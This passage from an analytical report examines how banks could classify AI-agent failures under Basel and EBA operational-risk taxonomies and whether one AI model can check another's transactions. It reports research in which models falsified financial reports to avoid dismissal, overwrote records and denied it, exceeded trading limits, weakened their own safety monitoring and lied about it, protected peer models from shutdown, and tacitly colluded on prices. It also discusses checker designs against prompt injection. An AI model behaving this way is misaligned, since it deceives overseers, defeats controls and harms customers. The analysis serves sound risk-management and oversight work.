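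But the Basel table does not require this choice. Two banks using the same agent could file the same mistake under different types, and anyone who pooled their data would see two small problems instead of one larger one.

### Can an agent commit internal fraud?

Internal fraud requires acts "of a type intended to" defraud, misappropriate property or circumvent rules, and at least one internal party must be involved. Kerviel met both conditions, since he forged emails and worked for the bank. An employee who told an agent to hide losses would also meet them, and the agent would just be the tool. It is harder to classify a case where an agent conceals something without being asked to.

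#### What the experiments found

In an early, well-known example from 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had a language model act as a trader in a simulation. The model traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. Its abilities are now outdated, but surveys of trading agents, such as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), still cite the experiment.

The Basel list oddly puts insider trading for private gain under internal fraud, but insider trading on the firm's own account under clients, products and business practices. An agent that trades on inside information for its employer would therefore fall outside internal fraud, however deceitful it was. The EBA moved all insider trading to internal fraud after its consultation, so a European bank would have to decide whether the agent intended to defraud anybody. This is harder to establish under the EU definition,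 which leaves out the Basel words about circumventing regulations and company policy, and an agent that breaks a rule to make money for the bank has not obviously misappropriated anything.

More recent models have gone further than hiding a motive. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the job of a company's financial manager. Each model read raw data files, calculated the annual result and reported it to the board. The researchers told the models that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal, and made them aware that their work might not be fully monitored. The files contained profits for 2020 and 2021 and losses for the next three years. Each model did the whole job five times.

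All four models reported the profitable years correctly every time. For 2024, the third year of losses, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3 did so in two. Each model also overwrote that year's raw data in one to three of its five runs. When later asked about the falsified reports, every model except GLM-4.5 denied changing the data, even when shown evidence. Five runs per model are too few for precise rates, but the behaviour was clearly not due to chance.

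Ling and colleagues found deception less often, across many more situations. Their 828 cases covered deception, discrimination, misuse of private data and breaches of numerical rules. In the deception cases, where a model might falsify a figure or leave out a fee, models broke the rules in between 7.0% (GLM-5) and 28.1% (o3-mini) of actions. In some of these cases, another AI model judged whether the wording was misleading. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 89% of a sample, and it was more likely to miss a misleading understatement than to flag one that wasn't there.

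Their portfolio management cases come closest to rogue trading. When a user explicitly asked for a trade above the position limit, all eight models refused. When the models had a return target and nobody asked them to break the limit, two exceeded it in more than 90% of their trades and another two in more than 30%.

#### The case for reading intent from behaviour

Banks and courts infer what people intended from what they did, and the same kind of evidence exists for agents. Incompetence would not explain the false reports from the models that Lu and colleagues tested. The models could do the arithmetic, since they reported every profit correctly. They gave false reports only when accurate ones would have put them at risk of dismissal, and some altered the records that would have exposed the falsehood.

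The Committee's phrase "acts of a type intended to defraud" could also refer to the kind of act rather than the state of mind of whoever performed it. Falsifying accounts would then qualify regardless of what went on inside the model. This reading also has a practical advantage, because a bank that classifies a concealed breach as a data entry error will probably work on its data entry and not address the concealment.

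#### The case against

The experimenters wrote both the pressure and the opportunity into the scenario. The model learned from human writing, so it may have been continuing a familiar story about an employee in trouble, and it might not act this way in an ordinary week at a bank. The results on position limits also fit negligence at least as well as intent. A model that refuses to break a limit on request, but breaks it while pursuing a target, may just be giving the limit too little weight.

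Reading the model's reasoning does not settle the matter. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues asked models to write one set of thoughts to show users and another to keep private, and to choose in each between a safe action and a harmful one that kept the model running. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its private ones. The private figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had requested those thoughts too. When reasoning models privately chose harm, their ordinary step-by-step reasoning also leaned toward harm in about 90% of cases for GLM-4.5, but only 36% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. An investigator who had only the reasoning logs would have missed most of Gemini's harmful private choices.

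Banks already find intent hard to judge in people. The EBA proposed separating intentional from accidental breaches of sanctions and money laundering rules. Banks replied that risk managers rarely know whether a breach was intentional when they record the loss, and may never find out. They also feared legal trouble if they labelled an employee's act intentional. The EBA dropped the distinction and now considers intent only where the bank can identify it objectively.

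The requirement of an internal party is a stronger obstacle. The European Commission defines an internal party as one that has a direct relationship to the institution, or one for which the institution is jointly liable. Employees and contractors fit, and a vendor might. An agent cannot be liable for anything, so it is closer to the bank's equipment than to its staff. Deloitte's advice to treat agents as accountable actors does not change this, because it concerns supervision, not legal status.

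Banks should probably keep internal fraud for cases in which a person intended the deception. They could file an agent's own concealment under execution, with a clear note that the agent concealed something. The note matters more than the event type, because investigators who read it will know not to accept the agent's account of what happened. Société Générale's control staff too often accepted Kerviel's account.

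### Separating cause, event and impact

*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) offers a classification that mostly avoids the problem of intent. It divides each incident into a cause, an event and an impact. The cause is the technical weakness, failed control or outside trigger that started the incident, the event is what the agent observably did wrong, and the impact is the consequence for the business. If planted text makes an agent send a payment to a fraudster, the cause is prompt injection, the event is the unauthorised payment and the impact is the lost money. An incident can have several causes and impacts, but the bank assigns it only one event to avoid counting it twice.

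Separating causes from events improves on risk registers that list prompt injection and unauthorised payments side by side as if they were separate risks. It also makes clear that engineers and security staff look after causes, while the business that uses the agent is responsible for events.

Two of Politano's events are easy to confuse. If hostile input from outside redirected the agent, as with a fraudulent invoice containing hidden instructions, the event is "unauthorized execution". If the agent exceeded its boundaries without outside manipulation, as the models did when they broke position limits in pursuit of a return target, it is an "autonomous policy violation". To tell them apart, the bank has to find out whether somebody tampered with the input, which is usually easier than working out what a model intended.

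The rule is less clear in other cases, including one of Politano's own examples. A user exploits weak identity checks to claim a large refund, and the agent pays it through its legitimate access. An outsider has manipulated the agent, so under the rule this seems to be unauthorised execution, but Politano labels it "external fraud". Politano may mean to distinguish lying to an agent about the facts from giving it new instructions, but one message could easily do both.

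Failures caused by pressure from insiders are also hard to classify, because a manager who urges an agent to exceed its limit has manipulated it but is not an outside attacker. In some of Ling and colleagues' cases, the user made a legitimate request while a manager, client or counterparty pushed the agent to break a rule. Between 7.8% and 48.1% of actions in these cases were violations, depending on the model.

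The rule uses the cause to decide the event type, but Politano also argues that the risk is unauthorised execution regardless of what triggered it. These positions are hard to reconcile. If a bank doesn't find the planted text, it will record a policy violation and have to reclassify the incident if the text turns up later. A single event type called "unauthorised action", with any attacker recorded under causes, would be simpler and closer to Politano's principle.

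A bank would still have to translate the result into Basel types, which do not separate cause, event and impact. Fraud is partly a cause, failed processing is an event, and damage to physical assets is closer to an impact. This mixture is one reason a single agent failure can match several types.

### Lessons from cyber risk

Cyber risk raised a similar problem before agents did. A hacker who steals money commits external fraud, an employee who steals customer data commits internal fraud, and an attack that shuts down a payment system causes business disruption. A bank that sorts its losses only by type cannot easily see how much cyber incidents cost it in total.

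In 2021 a group consisting mostly of economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond proposed a solution. Curti, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Definition and Classification for Financial Risk Management*, kept the Basel type and added five other facts to each record:

- whether the incident was deliberate
- what it led to, such as theft of funds or a data breach
- whether it started inside the bank or outside
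- the method of attack
- the asset that the attacker exploited

They listed ten attack methods, including phishing and malware, along with codes for "other" and "unknown", and expected the list to grow. They also allowed one incident to be recorded as several losses, each classified separately and linked by a reference number. This would suit agents well, because if a manipulated agent leaked customer data and also paid a fraudster, the bank could record two linked losses without deciding which one defined the incident.

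The EBA chose a lighter approach, adding labels called attributes to its event types. It had planned a separate category for cyber losses, but replaced it with an attribute because such losses could fall under many types. The taxonomy has fifteen attributes, four of which identify the line of business. A bank assigns each loss one type and every attribute that applies. The EBA decided not to record causes separately because it thought the types, categories and attributes would reveal the main ones. In *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy*, the industry body ORX welcomed the cyber attribute, which matches one it is adding to its own collection of loss data.

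The two schemes would record a refund obtained by prompt injection differently. Curti and colleagues would record a deliberate theft of funds from outside, classed as external fraud and carried out through software. None of their ten methods quite describes prompt injection, so the method would be "other" until somebody added a code. Under the EU rules, the refund would be fraud by a client, probably with the cyber attribute, since EU law counts unauthorised use of a bank's systems as a cyberattack. Either record would show an investigator that there had been an attack, but not that an AI agent had approved the refund.

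The mistaken €40,000 payment is harder to classify under either scheme. Curti and colleagues cover only incidents that endanger information security or break security or acceptable-use policies, and a misread credit note may do neither. The EBA's taxonomy covers every operational loss but has no attribute for AI. Even so, experts quoted in WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* believe its attributes could help banks track AI risk.

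The closest attribute is "model risk". The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires it for the categories "model methodology" and "model implementation and use", permits it for "data management" and forbids it for all others. A bank that records the €40,000 as an ordinary processing failure therefore cannot mark it as model risk. It could choose "model implementation and use", which is also under execution, but that implies the bank set up or used the model incorrectly. "Model methodology" would be worse, because every loss in that category receives the attribute for legal risk from misconduct, even if it was an honest mistake.

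A bank could avoid these strained classifications by adding a yes-or-no attribute for agents to any type of loss, even if no one could agree on what the agent intended. The bank could also add a code for prompt injection to Curti and colleagues' list of methods. The attribute should apply only when something the agent did, or failed to do, contributed to the loss. If it applied whenever an agent had taken any part in a transaction, it would eventually cover most of the bank's losses and be useless for finding the ones that agents caused.

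## Which agent failures does the Basel taxonomy miss?

The Basel event types sort losses, so a failure that costs the bank nothing does not belong in any of them. Some entries, such as "transaction type unauthorised (with monetary loss)", include this condition in their wording. The Basel Committee also lets banks leave out events with a net loss below €20,000, and national supervisors may raise that to €100,000 for larger banks. The threshold matters for agents because they often make many small transactions. If an agent wrongly refunds €30 to each of 900 customers, the bank loses €27,000. If the refunds share a cause, the bank has to record them as one loss event, but staff who treat them as 900 separate mistakes may record nothing.

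Other failures cost the bank nothing at first but a lot later, when a regulator fines it or a customer sues. Under the Committee's rules, the bank must date a legal loss no later than when it sets money aside for it. If an agent overcharges customers in 2026 and the bank sets up a reserve in 2030, the loss may enter the data for 2030, by which time the bank has probably replaced the agent several times. If nobody sues or investigates, the loss never enters the data. Whether a bank records such a failure therefore depends less on how serious it was than on whether someone outside the bank noticed it and had a legal claim.

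### Misconduct without a loss

An agent can break a rule without causing a loss if the event the rule guards against does not happen, just as disconnecting a smoke alarm does no damage unless there is a fire. Weakened monitoring is particularly worrying because it also makes later failures harder to find.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine programming work weakened its internal safety monitoring. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, which suggests an agent too intent on finishing its task rather than one trying to escape oversight, but it also said it had no satisfying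 explanation yet.

If this happened at a bank, it would resemble internal fraud, which includes circumventing company policy, although the problem of intent would remain. But without a loss, the bank would have nothing to classify, and its loss data would look the same whether or not the monitoring worked. The damage might also grow in the meantime. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot in real time and can compound if it keeps working in the bank's systems.

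A loss database was arguably never meant to hold every broken rule. Banks also keep records of security incidents, failed controls and audit findings, and weakened monitoring would belong there. But someone has to discover it first, and the bank can't rely on asking the agent, as the false denial in OpenAI's case shows.

### Breaches that make money

An agent with a profit target may break a rule to make more money. In tests by Ling and colleagues, some models exceeded position limits while pursuing a return target, and such trades can easily be profitable.

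Suppose an agent has a limit of €10 million and buys €15 million of bonds. If the price falls by 2%, the unauthorised €5 million loses €100,000, and the bank has an operational loss to record. If the price rises by 2%, the same breach earns €100,000 and the bank records no loss. If prices are about as likely to rise as to fall, the bank's loss database will miss roughly half of these breaches, so any estimate of how often agents break limits that is based on it will be far too low. The gain slightly affects the capital formula, because the business indicator includes the bank's net trading result, but it is not distinguished there from other trading income.

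Kerviel's case shows how misleading a record of losses can be. His unauthorised trading was still in profit at the end of 2007, so there was no loss to record.

Agents can also discover profitable misconduct that nobody suggested to them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned through trial and error to manipulate another trader that followed market sentiment, which raised its profit by about 50%. Basel lists market manipulation under clients, products and business practices, so a bank would record the fine if a regulator caught it. The bank is less likely to record a profitable limit breach, because the breach usually harms nobody outside the bank who might complain.

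Profitable breaches are evidence about future losses, even though defenders are right that capital exists to absorb losses, not profits. Defenders can also point out that banks monitor limits directly and can discover a breach without a loss, but whether this helps depends on what managers do with the information. At UBS, a supervisor congratulated traders on the day's profit after they had broken a limit, and an agent's profits could just as easily make managers lenient.

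### Harm to outsiders

Harm to customers or the public counts as an operational loss only once the bank has to pay for it. For example, if competing banks let agents set their prices for loans, deposits and currency exchange, the agents might all keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, where each firm could win customers by charging less but none does so for long.

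Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in a simulated market of four firms, with an AI model setting each firm's price. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. Firms that competed fully would charge about 1.33, and a cartel maximising its joint profit would charge about 2.05. The prompt told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination or undercutting. The models could not communicate, but in each round they saw all four firms' prices from up to 20 previous rounds.

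Lee used the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. He combined them in eleven ways and ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for six of the combinations. In the middle column, 0% means the firms earned only the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned as much as a perfect cartel would.

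| Models setting the four prices | Share of a cartel's extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT's figure is low because its prices drifted so far above the cartel price that the firms lost too many sales, not because the firms competed. On average, customers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets were worse off than they would have been with a cartel.

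The models had a strong incentive to undercut one another, since a firm that charged 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. But Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both lowered their prices over roughly the first 30 rounds, then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. Their behavior resembled inattention to competitors more than collusion, but customers paid the same prices either way.

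#### Would this happen in real markets?

Lee tested one prompt in one artificial market, using small models with reasoning set to a minimum, so larger models may behave differently. The result for one model of each kind is also reassuring, since real competitors may well use different vendors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. High prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because the impatient ones have more to gain from undercutting now.

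On the other hand, the mixture of Gemini and Claude came closer to a perfect cartel than either model did alone, so variety is not a reliable protection. Lee also cites some evidence from a real market with simpler software. Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose once both had pricing software, but not when only one did. Similar behaviour may arise in trading. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, summarise simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading agents sustained collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent.

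#### When the harm becomes a loss

The Basel taxonomy lists antitrust under clients, products and business practices, so a bank that pays a fine or settlement for price fixing records a loss. But Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and these models made none. Customers could therefore overpay for years without any bank having a loss to record.

It would also be hard to decide which firm to punish. When two Gemini firms competed with two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms kept prices up, while the DeepSeek firms charged slightly less and earned more. An authority would have to choose between the firms that led prices upward and the followers that gained more from it.

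The framework is deliberately narrow on this point, because operational risk capital exists to keep banks solvent and other laws protect customers. Requiring a bank to hold more capital would not repay customers who had overpaid. This defence is convincing, but it assumes that competition law will deal with the harm. That is doubtful for tacit collusion between agents, so the more important gap is probably in competition law rather than in the Basel taxonomy.

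### Poor decisions within the agent's authority

An agent may follow every rule a bank sets, such as a limit or a list of permitted transactions, and still decide badly.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) show how easily judgement can fail in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They had AI models trade a single asset whose true value the researchers controlled, and gave each model a signal of that value. When the models also read mixed, generic market commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. The researchers then added eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models often sold an asset that was already underpriced, but they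 did not break any trading rule.

People also make errors of judgement. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a $45 billion discretionary fund that had to sell assets to reduce its borrowing. A bank that lost money through similarly bad judgement would normally call it a market loss, and there is no obvious reason to treat a loss from an agent's bad judgement differently.

#### Drawing the line

A bank could separate operational losses from credit, market and strategic ones by asking three questions in order:

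1. **Did the agent stay within its authority?** If it exceeded a limit or made a type of transaction it was not allowed to make, the loss is operational, even if a price movement caused it.
2. **Did the process work as the bank intended?** If the agent misread a document, used outdated data or skipped a required check, the loss is also operational.
3. **If the answer to both is yes, what caused the loss?** A borrower's failure to repay is credit risk, a fall in prices is market risk, and a product that nobody wants is strategic risk.

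Suppose an agent lends €500,000 to a bakery that later goes bankrupt. If the agent read the accounts correctly and applied the bank's lending criteria, the loss is a credit loss. If it misread annual revenue of €90,000 as €900,000, the process failed and the loss has an operational cause.

Even then, the bank might not record an operational loss. The Basel Committee excludes credit-related operational losses from the loss data if the bank already accounts for them in its capital for credit risk. It makes no such exception for market risk, so if the agent made the same mistake when buying the bakery's bonds for the bank's trading desk, the loss would count as operational. A bank that uses agents mostly for lending could therefore record no operational losses even if its agents misread documents every week.

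The second question is hardest to answer when the agent's judgement is itself the problem. The models in the experiment by Ross and colleagues did not misread anything. They believed commentary that they should have doubted. A single trade of this kind looks like bad judgement, but a long series suggests that the bank gave the job to an agent that could not do it, which is an inadequate process. (If somebody planted the commentary to move the price, external fraud is also a possibility.)

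Setting a standard in advance would help, such as requiring the agent to match the bank's own analysts on a set of past cases. If the agent met the standard, its losses would count as credit or market losses; otherwise they would count as operational. Without such a standard, the bank would have to classify each loss after it happened, when almost any bad decision looks like a broken process and the managers responsible would prefer to blame the market.

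Banks hold separate capital against credit and market losses, so the taxonomy can be defended for leaving them out. But the Basel standards set no specific capital charge for strategic losses and mostly leave them to the board. That seems right for an agent that designs an unpopular savings account. But replacing loan officers with agents is also a strategic decision, and if it turns out badly, the cost may be spread over thousands of slightly worse loans that nobody traces back to that decision.

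### Failures that no single agent or firm commits

The Basel event types describe failures at one bank, and banks usually look for the process, person or system responsible. But sometimes each agent or firm behaves acceptably, and the problem arises only from their combined actions.

#### Inside one bank

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 credit agents that assessed two groups of applicants. The groups were equally creditworthy, but one had short credit histories, so the agents' estimates for it were less certain. Cautious lenders mark applicants down for uncertainty. If two applicants both deserve a score of 70, for instance, the one with a long history might get 67 and the other 58.

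The check on each agent tested only whether it treated applicants with the same final score the same way, and every agent passed every time. But the agents also became more or less cautious in response to a shared signal about the bank's loan losses, and over 400 steps the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the researchers added a monitor that measured the overall gap and reduced some agents' authority whenever it grew too wide, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The monitor's task was unrealistically easy because it could measure the gap directly and act without delay. The researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, present the simulation as an illustration of the mechanism rather than an estimate of what happens in real lending.

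Permissions can combine badly in a similar way. One agent might be allowed to update suppliers' bank details and another to pay approved suppliers. If a fraudster persuades the first agent to enter a new account number, the second will send the money there, and neither will have exceeded its permissions.

The taxonomy can classify the consequences of both failures. The bank would record the stolen payment as external fraud and, if rejected applicants sued, the settlement as a discrimination loss. But the record might not show that the agents had caused the problem together. Someone who reviewed them one at a time might conclude that nothing was wrong with any of them.

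#### Across many firms

The same problem can arise across banks that rely on one model. Suppose 50 banks use it to pay suppliers, and a vendor update makes it misread some invoices. If each bank loses €15,000, the total is €750,000, but no bank has to record its loss because each is below the €20,000 threshold. If each loses €40,000, the losses appear as 50 records in 50 databases. The Committee tells a bank to group its own losses when they share a root cause, but this rule does not link losses at different banks. If the vendor of an outsourced service covers the cost of a failure, the Committee does not count that cost as the bank's operational loss.

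A change of model may be hard to notice even at one firm. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a vendor's upgrade can alter how a trading strategy performs without triggering any alert, because no individual component is broken.

Firms can also lose money together without sharing a supplier. Aldridge and Krawciw cite August 2007, when one or more large quantitative funds had to sell shares quickly. The sales pushed prices against many other funds with similar portfolios, although the funds had no formal connection. They also simulated two trading agents with made-up data and found that crowding into similar trades could raise the risk of simultaneous large losses from 39.2% to 79.3%.

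Ross and colleagues explain why adding more agents may not average out their mistakes. They separated each model's trading decisions into a part that responded to the gap between price and true value and a remainder. For *N* models whose remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average remainder is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues tested seven models in 64 trading situations and estimated the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. So the average of even a very large group would have about half the variance of a single model. If the models had been independent, averaging 100 of them would have reduced the variance to 1% of a single model's.

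More capable models were more alike in this respect, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Buying from a different vendor may therefore protect less than it seems to, and the problem may grow as models improve.

Similarity can also be beneficial. In the simulated market, replacing random traders with AI models brought prices closer to the true value, because the models mostly agreed on the right answer. But when the models were all given the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader was an AI model. This is close to a worst case, because the models all received the same eight comments every round, and real traders do not all read the same material.

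Some evidence suggests that AI traders would copy one another less than people do. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, when researchers repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals, the models followed their own private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for people. Chains of imitation appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the people's. These results do not contradict those of Ross and colleagues, because agents that never copy each other can still make the same mistake if they read the same news and interpret it the same way.

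If each bank records only its own losses, supervisors can add them up after an ordinary outage, because every bank would record a system failure on the same date. This works less well when an update causes small errors over several months, because the banks may file them under different event types and not realise that they have a common cause.

### Do risk assessments, near-miss reports and scenario analysis fill the gaps?

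The broadest defence of the framework is that banks use more than loss data to manage operational risk. In a risk assessment, staff identify what could go wrong in their work and judge whether their controls would prevent it. Near-miss reports cover incidents that could have caused a loss but did not. In scenario analysis, experts describe a severe but plausible event and estimate what it would cost. The capital standard does not discuss near misses or scenarios, but banks commonly use all three tools. The table shows how well the tools cover each kind of failure, with joint failures split in two.

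| Failure | When the bank records an operational loss | Coverage by the other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct without loss | Never, unless a fine or claim follows | Good, if somebody detects it |
| Profitable breach | After a fine, if there is one | Good, if reports include gains |
| Harm to outsiders | When the bank reserves for a claim or pays | The bank's own costs only |
| Poor decision within authority | Never, if the process worked | Little, and mostly a matter for credit, market and strategic risk |
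| Joint failure inside a bank | When money is lost or somebody sues | Good, if the bank monitors combined results |
| Joint failure across firms | Each bank records its own share, if large enough | The bank's own share only |

**Near-miss reports** help most with misconduct that causes no loss and breaches that make a profit. A limit breach that made money is clearly a near miss, because the price could have moved the other way. It is less clear whether weakened monitoring counts, since it would hide a loss rather than cause one. A broader definition would settle this. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm", including harm to people outside the firm.

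OpenAI's experience suggests that such reports are worth the effort. In September 2026 the company announced a process for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and published six reports with it (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). In separate work on long-running agents, OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. A bank that records only losses would have fewer failures to build tests from.

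But the process is internal and voluntary, as an analyst noted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Near-miss reporting in banks has a similar weakness, because it relies on staff to report events that caused no loss and may embarrass them. Staff might be even less willing to report a profitable breach, because it may have contributed to their bonus.

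Risk assessments could cover joint failures inside a bank only if somebody assesses the agents as a group. If each department assesses its own agent, the bank will repeat the mistake in the Santander simulation, where every individual check found no problems.

Scenario analysis can estimate the cost of failures that have never happened, such as a week without the bank's main AI vendor. It is less useful for harm to outsiders because it measures the cost to the bank. If agents overcharged customers by €400 million and the bank expected a €50 million fine, the scenario would show a loss of €50 million. A scenario for tacit collusion might show no loss if lawyers thought it was legal.

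None of the three tools lets a bank assess how much other firms depend on the model it uses. The bank may also struggle to establish its own dependence. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same underlying models, and that no single firm can fully assess this reliance. A bank might pay for a backup vendor and discover during an outage that both vendors used the same model.

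Supervisors are better placed to investigate because they can ask every bank which models it relies on and compare how different banks' agents trade. Economists have measures of herding that could help, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied them to agents trading in live markets.

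## Can one AI model check another's transactions?

Ross and colleagues found that trading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. This also matters inside a single bank, because maker-checker relies on a second party to catch the first one's mistakes. Paying people to approve every transaction would use up much of what a bank saves by using agents, so the bank has a reason to make the checker an agent too. AWS's *Preparing for agentic AI* recommends maker-checker for agents at financial firms and allows either people or other agents to supervise critical actions.

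A second approval is useful only if the checker can notice something the maker missed or hid. Maker-checker therefore relies on the checker's information, interests and errors being independent of the maker's. Leeson defeated the control at Barings by running both the front and back offices. With two AI models, each of these three kinds of independence can fail even if the bank has kept their roles separate.

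### Separate information

A checker who sees only what the maker provides can confirm that the information is consistent, but not that it is true. This can easily happen with two AI agents because they tend to work from the same documents. If a prompt injection in an invoice gets the maker to pay a fraudster's account, the checker receives the same planted text, plus the maker's summary, which presents the account as correct.

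In Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, a second model can approve riskier commands in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The engineers removed the explanations because the agent might use them to mislead the checker, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. They removed the material because attackers plant instructions in it. In tests, a version that received everything was worse at catching commands that went beyond what the user wanted.

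Because of this restriction, when the agent cancels a job by number, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A bank's checker would have a similar problem with a €12,000 payment order that came without an invoice. It would need its own access to purchase orders and supplier records to work out what the bank owed before looking at the maker's figure.

### Separate interests

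A human checker normally has no share in the maker's bonus and could be fired for approving a fraud. AI agents have no bonuses or careers, so they lack the usual motives for collusion. But models often judge the work of similar models leniently.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models judge other models' answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, includes an analysis of 7,489 judgements by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After adjusting for differences in judges' strictness and in the quality of models' answers, it found that judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges tended to give their own families higher scores, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

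Hiding the maker's identity from the checker would probably not reduce the checker's bias much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%.

Some of this apparent favouritism may be deserved, because a family's answers may really be better, a problem *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises with simple comparisons. Some of it may also be shared error. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to hard questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers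 as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as correct whichever model wrote it, so shared error can produce this leniency without any preference for the judge's own family.

There is also evidence of something closer to collusion. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. Fortune (2026) reported that some models assigned to grade another model altered its scores. These experiments involved models facing shutdown, not payments. A checker that approves invoices isn't deciding whether another model gets shut down, unless the bank tells it that too many rejections will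 get the maker replaced. It would be sensible to leave that out of the checker's instructions.

### Separate errors

Even a well-informed and impartial checker misses some bad payments. How many get through depends on whether the maker and the checker go wrong on the same cases. Suppose the maker is wrong on a share *p* of cases and the checker on a share *q*, where the checker is wrong if it approves a bad payment or rejects a good one. Both are then wrong on this share of cases:

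*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are wrong on exactly the same cases. The formula follows from scoring each error as 1 and each correct decision as 0. The share of cases on which both are wrong is then the average of the product of the two scores. That average equals the product of the separate averages, *pq*, plus the covariance, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

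Suppose the maker and checker models are each wrong on 2% of payments. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04%, or 40 payments in 100,000. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, it adds 0.98 percentage points, so both are wrong on 1.02%, or 1,020 payments in 100,000. That is about 25 times as many, although neither model is less accurate. The checker would catch 98% of the maker's errors if the errors are independent, but only 49% if ρ is 0.5.

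A correlation that looks moderate can mean even more missed errors if the two models' error rates differ. If the maker is wrong on 2% of cases and the checker on 10%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.43, and at that value the checker misses every error the maker makes. A bank should therefore measure the share of the maker's errors that the checker catches, because neither the checker's overall accuracy nor ρ alone is enough to determine it.

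#### How often models make the same mistakes

The broadest evidence is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Guessing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even those from different developers.

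Those figures start from cases in which both models are wrong, so they can't go directly into the formula. Kohli (2026) measured ρ itself in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, giving nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one.

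Maker-checker is stricter than a majority vote because a single objection stops the payment. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. A bank that required all nine to agree would have had to check the other 68% of pairs by hand and would still have accepted those errors. The test was harder than checking most payments, though. People disagree about many of these sentences, and each model differed from the majority of human annotators on 28–36% of them, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

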